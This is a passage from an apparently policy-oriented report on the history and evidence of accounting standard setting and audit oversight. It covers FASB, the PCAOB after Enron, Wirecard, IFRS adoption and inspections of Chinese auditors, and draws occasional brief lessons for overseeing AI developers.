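Section 108 requires the standard setter to have procedures for considering changes promptly, by majority vote, as business practices change. Acting quickly conflicts with giving proper notice, and in 2003 the SEC told FASB to finish its projects faster while still giving that notice. For urgent questions, FASB had a task force of about 13 part-time members, drawn from accounting firms, companies, universities and users of accounts. Companies could rely on the task force's answer once FASB had ratified it. A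 body that sets standards for a fast-changing technology would need something similar, since a practice may disappear before a full consultation on it ends.

Finally, the SEC retains final authority over accounting standards. It can write standards itself, and it can recognise a second private body or revise its policy if FASB stops meeting the conditions. It refers problems to FASB and expects prompt notice if FASB cannot resolve one in time. In 2003 the commission said it had rarely rejected a FASB standard and attributed this partly to its support for the board's independence.

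### Do common standards make accounts comparable?

Comparability is hard to measure, because two companies may report different profits through different accounting or simply because one had a better year.

De Franco, Kothari and Verdi (2011), in *The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability*, tried to separate the two. They treated a company's accounting as a function that turns economic events into reported earnings, and used the return on its shares to represent the events. For each company they took 16 quarters of data and fitted the line

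earnings = α + β × share return,

where earnings are a fraction of the company's market value. They then put one company's returns through both its own line and another company's line. The average gap between the two predictions, with a minus sign in front, is their measure. The closer it is to zero, the more comparable the accounting.

Suppose company A's line has α = 1% and β = 0.02, and company B's has α = 1.5% and β = 0.05. In a quarter when A's shares return 10%, A's line predicts earnings of 1.2% of market value and B's line predicts 2.0%, a gap of 0.8 percentage points. The pair's score is the average gap over all 16 quarters.

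In a random sample of pairs of American companies from 2005, the average gap was 5.1% of market value and the median was 2.7%. Pairs of banks had an average gap of 2.7%, compared with 4.2% for a bank paired with a manufacturer. One would expect this pattern if the measure measures something real, but it also suggests that differences between businesses affect the score.

When a company's comparability with its four closest peers was one standard deviation higher, analysts' forecasts of its earnings were about 23% more accurate and varied 27% less from one analyst to another. The company also had about 0.5 more analysts following it on average, a modest gain for a typical company with five.

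De Franco and colleagues also read 1,000 analysts' reports to see which companies the analysts used as comparisons. A one-standard-deviation rise in comparability raised the chance that an analyst picked a given company from 50% to 55%. A similar change in how close the two companies were in size raised it by 12 points. The measure therefore captures only part of what analysts mean by a comparable company.

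One reason to be careful with these results is that share returns explained only 12% of the variation in earnings on average, so the fitted lines describe each company's accounting only roughly. A third factor, such as how innovative a company is, might make both its accounts less comparable and its earnings harder to forecast. Analysts might also press the companies they follow to adopt similar methods, in which case the causation would run the other way.

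A larger limitation, for the question of whether standards work, is that every company in the sample was American and supposed to follow the same accounting principles. The study therefore has no comparison group without common standards. It is decent evidence that comparable accounts help the people who use them, but it does not show how much of that comparability came from FASB or the SEC.

Comparability also has drawbacks. The errors in analysts' forecasts were more alike for companies with more comparable accounts, possibly because the accounts left out the same kinds of debt or failed to write down the same kinds of asset. In a model by Fang, Iselin and Zhang (2017), common methods let investors learn about one company from another's accounts, but make each company's accounts describe its own business less precisely. The loss is greater for companies whose fortunes are more volatile.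 A common standard for AI developers might have the same drawback if their systems and risks differ widely.

### Lobbying the standard setter

The main criticism of private standard setting is that the companies that must follow a rule can pressure the body that writes it. In the early 1990s many companies paid staff partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and most recorded no expense for them. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies deduct the value of options from profit. Hinchman's *Fasten Seat Belts* described the board as under siege from protests through 1994. Companies took their complaint to Congress, and in 1995 FASB dropped the requirement.

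The next year the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, insisted on changes to the foundation's trustees to protect FASB from industry. FASB returned to stock options and in 2004, again over heavy opposition, issued a standard that required companies to record them as an expense. By then FASB had the funding Congress set up in 2002, but that year's accounting scandals had also made it harder to defend accounting that flattered profits.

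The opponents were right that the rule would change how companies paid people. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Could Stock Options Make a Comeback?* identifies the new standard as the main reason large companies moved from options alone to a mixture of options and shares. But if companies granted fewer options once they had to show the cost, the old accounts had probably made options look too cheap.

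*Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff 2025) discusses 35 instances of such lobbying since the 1940s, in the United States, in Britain and at the international standard setter. In recent decades American critics have increasingly appealed to members of Congress. In 2020 Congress twice postponed a FASB requirement on losses from debt securities. In late 2025 a proposed budget rider threatened to defund FASB's oversight body unless FASB withdrew a rule on tax disclosures (Lugo, *Accountants' New Warning*). The fee that funds FASB protects it from companies that might stop paying, but Congress created the fee and can threaten it.

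Defenders of the private arrangement reply that a government standard setter would face the same pressure, and the SEC's record supports them. In 1978 the commission rejected FASB's attempt to make all oil and gas companies account for exploration costs the same way. The SEC's chief accountant tried to impose a single method in 1986 and also failed. Becker, Daske and colleagues (2025) found in *How Political Ideology Stalled SEC's IFRS Adoption* that a partisan divide among commissioners stalled the decision on whether to adopt international accounting standards.

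Wirick and Gibbons found that when federal and state regulators set accounting rules for the industries they supervise, they subordinate those rules to their regulatory aims. Agencies may also be less independent than they once were. Stohr (2026), in *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*, reported that a June ruling put the White House in control of potentially dozens of agencies that had long operated independently.

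Leonard Savoie, who oversaw the Accounting Principles Board for the institute, gave a less flattering reason for the SEC to prefer a private standard setter. He wrote in 1974 that the commission got expert work while keeping a small accounting staff, and that the private board took almost all the criticism.

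## Enron and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

The SEC left accounting rules to a private board, and for most of the twentieth century it also let auditors supervise themselves. In 1933, Colonel Carter had told the Senate that "our conscience" audited the auditors. In 1977 the profession added a more formal, voluntary system in which accounting firms reviewed one another. That system lasted until Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001.

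### Firms reviewing firms

The peer review system began as an alternative to legislation. After the Penn Central railroad collapsed and some companies hid bribes to foreign officials from their auditors, Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings in 1977 on whether the federal government should regulate accountants. The accountants' institute, the AICPA, responded with its own plan. Charles Bowsher, who later chaired its oversight body, described the plan to senators in 2002. Firms that audited listed companies joined a section of the institute, and each hired another firm to review its operations and internal controls. A Public Oversight Board monitored these reviews and could criticise what it saw, but could not punish anyone.

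Bowsher believed that the early peer reviews had led to major improvements at large and small firms. But John Burton, an SEC chief accountant in the 1970s, warned in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching", and by 2002 many did. Reviewers skipped any audit that was under investigation or in litigation, so they missed the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

The disciplinary system was even weaker. When someone alleged that a firm had botched an audit, the institute's investigators did not normally see the firm's working papers or speak to the staff who had done the audit. They could not issue subpoenas or talk to the client. They waited for lawsuits to finish, which took years, and often published nothing. They were cautious partly because the law did not keep their investigations confidential, so shareholders suing a firm might have obtained whatever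 the investigators found.

The firms also controlled the Public Oversight Board's funding through their section of the institute, so the board could criticise them only as long as they were willing to fund it. Bowsher testified that the section had once cut off the funding to restrict the board's activities, and had insisted on a cap when the board received a new charter. The Public Oversight Board (2002) put its initial budget under that charter at $5.2 million.

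In January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a new regulatory plan he had worked out privately with the institute and the five largest firms. Nobody had consulted the Public Oversight Board, despite repeated assurances. Its members voted on 20 January to disband, reasoning that they could no longer oversee the profession and would mislead the public by appearing to do so.

### Arthur Andersen's two jobs

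By then Enron had failed. Its finance chief had run partnerships that did business with the company, and these deals let Enron keep debts off its balance sheet and report profits it had not made. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), an investigation found that Andersen had earned $5.7 million for advice that included how to account for the partnerships. Its auditors were therefore judging accounting that their own firm had helped to design. The investigators concluded that Andersen had apparently failed in its professional duties, and had not told Enron's board of concerns about the controls over these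 deals. The investigators were a committee of Enron's directors, who had an interest in sharing the blame, but Enron's corrections to four years of accounts support the criticism of the audits.

Even if Andersen had done no consulting for Enron, it would have risked losing $25 million a year by falling out with the company's managers, so the consulting fees alone do not explain all this.

Peer review did not catch the problem. Deloitte, another of the Big Five firms, gave Andersen a clean report, which Andersen published about a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Andersen collapsed in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen lost its other clients, as the theory that auditors protect their reputations would predict, but the risk of losing them had not stopped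 its Enron team from approving the accounts. Leonard Spacek, who ran Andersen in the 1950s, had warned that the profession could not keep the public's confidence without a workable plan for regulating itself.

GAO's *Accounting Profession* (2002), a letter to the Senate from Congress's audit agency, called the self-regulatory system "broken" and said the SEC had not overseen it effectively. In July, the SEC cited the "ineffectiveness" of the Public Oversight Board in a proposal published in the Federal Register.

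### What Congress changed

GAO considered four designs for a new overseer: a unit of the SEC, an independent government body housed within the SEC, a separate government agency, and a private body under SEC supervision. It preferred the independent body within the SEC, because members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate would answer more directly to the public. GAO also doubted that the SEC had the capacity to supervise a private body, since about 40% of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2001.

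Congress chose the private body anyway. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002, days after the bankruptcy of WorldCom, another Andersen client. It created the PCAOB, which GAO described later that year as having five full-time members appointed by the SEC.

| | Self-regulation, 1977–2002 | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Firms joined a section of their own institute | Every firm that audits a listed company must register |
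| Inspection | Each firm hired another firm to review it | The board's staff inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and others at least every three years |
| Discipline | Investigators relied on cooperation | The board can demand documents and testimony from registered firms, and can fine, suspend or bar them |
| Funding | The firms contributed voluntarily | Listed companies, and later also securities brokers, pay a compulsory fee |

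Inspecting audit firms is the largest part of the board's work. Its public inspection reports describe deficient audits without naming the companies audited. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls, its systems for preventing bad audits, stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. If it does not, the board publishes them, as it did in September 2026 when it expanded two earlier reports (PCAOB 2026). The chance to keep criticisms secret gives firms a reason to cooperate, but a company choosing an auditor may not learn of a serious weakness for more than a year.

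The Act also addressed Andersen's dual role as auditor and consultant by barring auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, financial computer system design, valuations and internal auditing. GAO had argued that auditors should not audit their own work or make management decisions, and most of the banned services would require them to do one or the other. Auditors may still give a client tax advice if its directors approve in advance, and they may sell consulting to companies they do not audit.

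The Act gave the audit committee, a group of independent directors, the power to hire, pay and supervise the auditor. This was meant to stop managers from dismissing an auditor who had challenged their figures. The Act also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years.

### The profession's standards on loan

The new board needed auditing standards from its first day but had not written any. In April 2003 it adopted the institute's standards as they then stood, on an interim basis, and promised to decide later which to keep, change or repeal. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the board has since written its own standards on matters such as planning an audit, supervising staff, keeping records and reporting the result.

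The most general of the borrowed standards stayed in force longest. Four of them covered the auditor's responsibilities, independence, training and due care. The general standards of 1948 had dealt with the last three of these subjects. In March 2023 the board proposed a single standard to replace them. It received 28 comment letters and adopted the new standard, AS 1000, in May 2024, 21 years after borrowing the originals.

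AS 1000 mostly reaffirmed the old principles, so the delay probably did little harm. The accompanying amendments gave auditors 14 days after issuing a report to assemble their final file, down from 45. The shorter deadline leaves less time for anyone to alter the papers improperly and lets inspectors start sooner. A standard that specified how to test an AI model would probably need replacing much sooner than one that set out lasting principles such as independence and care.

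### Do investors trust inspected auditors more?

The best-known test of the inspections uses share prices. When a company announces higher profits than analysts expected, its shares usually rise, and they should rise further if investors believe the number. Researchers estimate this with a line such as

share return = a + b × earnings surprise,

where the surprise is the difference between actual and expected earnings, as a fraction of the company's market value. Suppose the surprise is 1%. With b = 2 the shares return 2% more than they would have without it, and with b = 3 they return 3% more. A higher b suggests that investors find the earnings more credible.

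In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news after the PCAOB began overseeing a company's auditor, and that trading around annual reports also increased. Companies came under the new regime at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspectors reached that auditor. This let the researchers compare companies already under the regime with others still waiting.

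The staggered start helps separate the effect of inspections from the general recovery in trust after the scandals, which should have affected companies on both sides of the comparison. The result is good evidence that investors trusted the accounts more, but weaker evidence that the accounts were more accurate, since investors might have trusted an inspected auditor whose work had barely changed.

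Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman's *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) reached a less favourable result. It examined whether companies used the PCAOB's inspection reports to choose between auditors, and found no sign that audit firms' market shares responded to the reports. In earlier work with Gilles Hilary, Lennox had found that audit firms gained clients after clean peer reviews and lost them after bad ones. Companies apparently learned something from the much-criticised peer review reports that they did not learn from the PCAOB's.

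One likely reason is that a peer review gave an overall opinion on a firm's quality controls, while the PCAOB at first keeps its assessment of those controls secret. The two findings are compatible, because inspections could have made investors more confident in auditors as a group without helping anyone tell a good firm from a bad one.

### Wirecard and the expectation gap

Many people expect an audit to uncover any fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance, which falls short of certainty. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap. It exists partly because a well-organised fraud can include forged documents and false witnesses, and partly because auditors test samples and have limited time.

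EY, one of the remaining "Big Four" audit firms, approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In June 2020 EY could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard supposedly held through a trustee at two banks in the Philippines. The banks said Wirecard was not their client and the documents were false. Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. EY described an elaborate fraud involving several parties and said even very robust audit procedures might not uncover such a fraud.

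That defence is correct in general. But according to the Financial Times, EY went years without directly asking a Singapore bank about large sums that Wirecard claimed to keep there, and relied on documents and screenshots from the company and its trustee. Confirming a bank balance with the bank is one of an auditor's most basic tasks. Price Waterhouse had made a similar mistake with McKesson & Robbins's Canadian warehouses.

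The public expected more of Wirecard's audits than any audit can deliver, and better public explanation might narrow that gap. But EY also fell short of what auditors should have done, which explanation cannot fix. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

American standards addressed the same temptation. Under the due care standard that applied until AS 1000 replaced it, auditors were not to accept less than persuasive evidence just because they believed managers were honest. Auditors who work with the same managers year after year may still find this hard.

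Surveys are a poor measure of how well auditors are doing. A PCAOB board member cited a 2025 survey by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, in which 91% of institutional investors said they trusted the accuracy of audited accounts. But investors can trust accounts that are wrong, as Wirecard's investors presumably did until June 2020.

### Who pays the auditor

The company being audited chooses the auditor and pays the bill, although the report is for investors. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose a client, while the benefits of refusing go mostly to others. The practice persists because the company has the records and the money, and because investors are too numerous to hire an auditor together.

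The remedies tried so far reduce this conflict without removing it. The ban on consulting would have removed a large part of Andersen's income from Enron but left the audit fee. Audit committees put directors between the managers and the auditor, but directors may also prefer to avoid a public dispute over the accounts. Rotation brings in a new lead partner after five years, but the firm keeps the client.

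The European Union goes further and generally makes listed companies change the whole audit firm after ten years, though countries can allow longer. In 2002 GAO advised studying the idea before requiring it in the United States, which has never adopted such a rule. A new firm has less to protect, but the drawback is the loss of experience that Carter had warned about in 1933, which leaves the new auditors knowing less about where to look.

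Under all of these measures, each company still pays its own auditor. The levy under Sarbanes-Oxley funds the people who inspect auditors. Proposals for a similar body to oversee AI auditors would have to settle who pays the inspectors and who pays the auditors, because an auditor can still depend on the developer for its income even if its inspector is independently funded.

Audit firms also face a newer pressure from outside investors. Private equity funds had invested in 12 of the 25 largest American accounting firms by January 2026, up from none in 2020, by the same PCAOB board member's count. State laws require accountants to control the audit business, so a firm that takes this money splits in two, and the fund buys into the part that sells tax advice and consulting. Funds typically sell their stake after three to seven years. The money could pay for better audit technology, or it could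 push firms towards more profitable services. The board member worried about the second outcome but acknowledged it was too early to tell.

### Fewer deficient audits and a new board

Recent inspection results look very good for the largest firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits at the six largest firms that were deficient. An audit is deficient if the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, even if the accounts were correct.

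| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The failure rate in inspected audits across all firms fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Inspectors looked at parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Because they tend to pick risky audits, these figures overstate the failure rate for audits in general, but they can still show a trend if inspectors choose and judge audits the same way each year.

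*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, doubts the latest improvement in the Big Four's inspection results. It puts the chance that the improvement was luck at about 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the firms' deficiency rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%, not the reported 8%.

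The post also notes that the dates on the four new reports were spread over nine weeks, while the board had dated all four of the previous year's reports on the same day. A firm can privately challenge a draft finding before the board and then privately ask the SEC to review the final report. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

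Some evidence suggests that the decline in deficiency rates was not simply due to more lenient inspections. In September 2025, months before the board's new members arrived, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Ho, 2025) reported falling rates at the six largest firms. The improvement was also not confined to politically influential firms. Jha reports that the rate at small American firms outside the global networks fell from 53% to 32%. At foreign members of the global networks it rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which would be surprising if inspectors had simply become lenient with everyone.

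Audits most likely did improve, but by less than the fall from 20% to 8% suggests. In October 2026, its chairman said the board was still working to identify the causes of the fall.

The doubts arise because the board's political position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. In 2002 GAO had also preferred an oversight body within the SEC, though one with Senate-confirmed members and control over its own decisions.

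The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, and the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. The Supreme Court had made such replacements easier in 2010 by ruling that the SEC could dismiss members without showing cause. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the levy that funds the board by 18.4% to $306 million. The SEC cut the chairman's pay by 52%. Compulsory funding had freed the board from depending on the accounting firms, but the SEC still controls its budget.

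In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). A strategic review was already under way, and the board had begun asking for public comments on it in March (PCAOB, 2026). *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that accounting firms told the board its inspectors should pay less attention to paperwork and minor technical breaches. The board's investor advisers wanted more attention to the highest risks, including auditors based in China.

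In November, the board approved the resulting plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 that still needed the SEC's approval. The board plans to modernise the standards, find deficient audits faster and focus enforcement on misconduct that causes financial harm (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

Inspections may change the most. Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessment of which clients and accounts are risky, and called this "our No. 1 priority" in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said the board might then inspect more audits. Firms know their clients far better than inspectors do, so the approach could direct scarce staff to the riskiest audits. But a firm's assessment would miss any risky client the firm had failed to recognise, so inspectors would still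 need to choose some audits independently to find out how often that happens.

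## International accounting and auditing standards

In 1993 Daimler-Benz, the German maker of Mercedes cars, made a profit of 615 million Deutschmarks (DM) under German accounting rules and a loss of DM 1.8 billion under American ones. Both figures come from the company's annual report for that year, *Positioning for the future*.

Daimler had to work out the American figure because in October 1993 it became the first German company to list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Breeden (1993), in *The Listing of Shares of Daimler-Benz in the U.S. Securities Market*, a speech as SEC chairman, had welcomed the plan as "a new beginning in the world of corporate finance". Daimler reconciled its accounts to American principles for American investors by starting from the German profit and adjusting it item by item.

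One important difference was the treatment of provisions, the amounts a company sets aside for losses it expects. German law allowed much larger provisions than American rules did. Suppose a company earns 100 in a good year and loses 50 in the next. If it sets aside 60 in the good year and releases it in the bad year, it reports profits of 40 and then 10. A company that is not allowed to set the money aside reports a profit of 100 and then a loss of 50. The two-year total is 50 either way, but only the second company's accounts show when the business lost money. The rationale for the German approach was that a company that reports less profit in good years pays smaller dividends and keeps more money to repay its lenders.

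Daimler also changed several accounting methods in 1993 to bring its German accounts closer to American practice. The changes, some of which reduced provisions, produced a one-time gain of DM 2.6 billion before tax and made that year's profit harder to compare with earlier ones. Daimler's ordinary business lost DM 1.1 billion, and the company acknowledged that it had made a net profit only because of lower taxes and the accounting changes.

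Some costs were never deducted from profit under German rules. In 1993 Daimler bought control of Fokker, a Dutch aircraft maker, for more than its share of Fokker's net assets. It deducted DM 841 million of the difference, called goodwill, directly from its reserves. American rules required companies to deduct goodwill from profit over up to 40 years.

Investors could not apply a simple correction to Daimler's German figures. For 1992 the two sets of rules gave almost the same profit, about DM 1.45 billion in Germany and DM 1.4 billion in the United States, so a comparison for that year alone would have made the differences look minor. Removing the excess provisions added DM 5.8 billion to shareholders' equity, so Daimler looked richer but less profitable under American rules. In April 1994 the Los Angeles Times' *Daimler-Benz Reports Worst Performance Since WWII* (1994) reported a loss of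 $1.08 billion under American rules, while the company was proposing a dividend of DM 8 a share.

### From a London board to European law

Reconciliation helps investors in one country, but a company with shareholders in five countries might need five sets of figures. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London, publishes an alternative, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Like FASB's standards, these bind companies only where a public authority adopts them.

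In 2002, the European Union adopted a regulation requiring most listed companies based in the EU to use IFRS for financial years starting in 2005 or later, according to Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*. The rule covered consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company with its subsidiaries. It generally exempted private companies and those that traded only on less regulated markets, such as London's Alternative Investment Market. Companies that had listed only debt, or that already reported under American rules, could wait two more years.

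The European Commission must endorse each of the London board's standards before it becomes law in the EU, after advice from a technical group and a vote by the member states. In 2004 the Commission endorsed the standard on financial instruments but left out passages that European banks had opposed. Endorsement gives a public authority control over a privately written standard, which matters if the drafters make a mistake or ignore local conditions. But if every country removed different passages, companies could all claim to follow IFRS while following different rules.

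Many countries outside the EU also adopted the standards. Christensen and colleagues studied 35 countries that required IFRS by 2009, and 11 of them, including Hong Kong and Turkey, were outside the EU and its associated states. Japan had not switched to IFRS.

The United States did not adopt IFRS for its own companies. Until 2007, a foreign company listed there had to reconcile its accounts to American principles, as Daimler had done. The SEC then dropped this requirement for foreign companies that follow IFRS exactly as the London board issues them, so a company that used the EU's exemptions for banks would not qualify. The decision achieved interoperability but not full comparability, because American companies must still use American principles.

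Auditing standards have been adopted less uniformly. Another private board, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). The EU's 2006 audit directive let the Commission make them binding across the bloc, but allowed countries to apply national standards until it did. Many countries base their national standards on the ISAs, and some, including Britain, add their own requirements. The PCAOB writes separate standards for audits of companies listed in the United States.

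These differences may matter less than differences in accounting rules. The ISAs, like the PCAOB's standards, require an auditor to attend the stock count if the stock is material, unless attending is impracticable. But a reader who sees that an audit followed "international standards" still needs to know which national version the auditor used and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

### New standards or better enforcement?

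Most European companies switched to IFRS at about the same time, which let researchers test whether common standards help investors. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) examined 26 countries. Its sample included more than 3,100 companies that had to switch, according to *Economic Consequences of IFRS Reporting* (Leuz, 2008), a summary by one of the researchers. The study measured how easily investors could trade the shares (liquidity), the return they demanded for holding them (the cost of capital), and the companies' market value.

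Liquidity rose around the time of the switch to IFRS, but only in the EU and in countries with a strong rule of law. Daske and colleagues warned against crediting the gains "solely or even primarily" to the new standards, because many governments had tightened enforcement at the same time. The gains were also smaller in monthly data, which should better isolate the effect of the new accounts.

Other studies also pointed to benefits. Christensen and colleagues' review cites several papers that found more foreign investment in companies from countries that adopted IFRS, including DeFond and others (2011), which studied foreign funds. Studies of the accounts themselves disagree more. Some found an improvement, including Barth and others (2012), which compared IFRS accounts with American ones, while others found no change or a decline.

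Luzi Hail, who worked on both the 2008 and 2013 studies, questioned in his business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, whether requiring even high-quality standards makes accounts more informative or comparable. Accounting standards leave much to managers' judgement, and new rules do not change what managers want to report. The pump company's managers expected to sell each pump for $96 and recorded a loss of $100,000. If they had wanted to report better results, they could have forecast a price of $106 and recorded no loss under the same rule.

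To separate the effects of standards from those of enforcement, Christensen and colleagues used a gap in the EU's regulation, which required member states to take appropriate measures to make companies comply but did not specify them. Some countries overhauled their enforcement and others did little. The researchers asked national regulators, technical partners at PwC and some academics what had changed in each country, and checked public records.

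They identified five countries that substantially tightened enforcement when IFRS became mandatory: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. (Norway is outside the EU but follows its securities rules.) All five began selecting published accounts for review without waiting for a complaint. Some also created new agencies, increased penalties or gave supervisors more resources.

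The main measure of liquidity was the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a share and the price at which the investor can sell it:

spread = (buying price − selling price) ÷ the midpoint between them.

The median spread in the study was 1%, equivalent to buying a share for €10.05 and selling it for €9.95. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that their customers know more about the company than they do. Better accounts should reduce that fear and make trading cheaper. The researchers also combined the spread with three other measures into a single liquidity score.

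With 613,752 quarterly observations of companies from 2001 to 2009, they estimated an equation that looks roughly like this:

log(spread) = b₁ × (IFRS, enforcement tightened) + b₂ × (IFRS, rest of the EU) + b₃ × (IFRS, outside the EU) + company characteristics + country, industry and time effects.

Each term in brackets is 1 for a company in that group after its first year-end under the mandate, and 0 otherwise. A negative b means trading became cheaper after the switch.

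The timing of those first accounts also helped to rule out other explanations. The EU was introducing new laws on insider trading, prospectuses and takeovers in the same period, but each law took effect on a single date for all of a country's listed companies, whereas the date of the switch to IFRS depended on when a company's financial year ended. A company with a December year-end counted as having switched from the first quarter of 2006, and one with a June year-end from the third. The gains in the EU remained in comparisons between companies in the same country and quarter that had and had not yet switched.

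| Companies | Accounting standards | Enforcement | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the five countries | Switched to IFRS | Tightened at the same time | Rose by 18–23% |
| In the rest of the EU | Switched to IFRS | No substantial change at the time | No clear gain |
| In IFRS countries outside the EU | Switched to IFRS | No substantial change at the time | No clear gain |
| Already using IFRS voluntarily, in the five countries | Little or no change | Tightened | Rose |
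| In Japan | Kept Japanese standards | Tightened | Rose |

In the five countries, the improvement saved investors in the average company between $0.35 million and $1.5 million a year in trading costs, and investors in the median company between $0.11 million and $0.29 million.

Companies that already used IFRS gained liquidity only in the countries that tightened enforcement. If comparability itself made trading cheaper, they should have gained wherever their competitors adopted the same standards, because investors could now compare them with more companies. British, Dutch and Norwegian standards were also fairly close to IFRS before 2005, so the switch itself changed relatively little in three of the five countries where liquidity rose.

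Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, read the same results differently, as suggesting that both the standards and the enforcement had helped, with the largest benefits where countries changed both together. Christensen and colleagues concede that their data cannot fully separate the two effects in the five countries, where both changes happened at once. They also had to judge which enforcement changes were substantial, and left out Denmark because its reform seemed more gradual, although including it made little difference. Governments that took enforcement seriously may also have made other improvements, such as in how they regulated auditors.

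Common standards nevertheless seem unlikely to produce the benefit by themselves. If they did, liquidity should have risen in well-run countries that adopted IFRS without tightening enforcement, but there was little sign of this. Standards may still be important. Every country in the study, including Japan, already had accounting standards, so the study compared one set of rules with another, not with having no rules. The result is therefore a poor guide to AI auditing, where agreed criteria are often missing.

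Liquidity is also an indirect measure of comparability. Stricter reviews may make a company's accounts more accurate and its shares cheaper to trade without making the accounts easier to compare with another company's.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

Regulators can usually enforce their rules only within their own country, but companies sell shares abroad. An American who invests in a Chinese company listed in New York may rely on an opinion from an auditor in Shanghai or Hong Kong. Like any auditor of a company listed in the United States, that auditor must register with the PCAOB, but the working papers behind the opinion are in China. Even if inspectors cannot see them, the opinion looks the same to investors as one from an auditor whose work inspectors have checked.

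Each country could trust the other's inspectors. This would save much duplicated work, but it is safe only if both sets of inspectors are competent and about equally strict. A regulator would find that hard to judge without seeing some of the files itself.

The PCAOB usually gets access to foreign auditors by agreement with their regulators. A PCAOB news release announced such an arrangement with Cyprus in December 2025. The board can also punish foreign auditors. PCAOB's *All International Updates* records a $25 million fine on KPMG's Dutch firm in April 2024, the largest the board had imposed.

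China refused to give the PCAOB full access for years, citing national security and state secrets. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The PCAOB must determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting or investigating audit firms (government notice published by Justia, 2021). Under the original law, a company would lose the right to trade its shares in the United States if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two years.

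The law penalized the listed companies, although they could not open their auditors' files without their government's consent. This was hard on companies that had done nothing wrong, but it gave the Chinese government a reason to negotiate. In 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which started the count towards delisting.

The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. Gensler (2022), then chair of the SEC, said in *SEC Statement on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations of Audit Firms* that China had never before made such detailed and specific commitments to allow inspections. Inspectors still had to test whether China would keep these commitments. They began work in Hong Kong the following month, with about 200 companies facing delisting, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh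 warning on China inspections*. The PCAOB's chair warned that anything short of complete access would violate the agreement.

In December the PCAOB announced that it had received "complete access" and cancelled its 2021 determinations, as Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reported. The board said this was possible only because of the leverage the delisting law gave it. The board had an interest in praising a law that increased its power, but its explanation is plausible because more than a decade of talks without the threat of delisting had not secured full access.

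The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in May 2023. That November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in settlements. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, over audit work for the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

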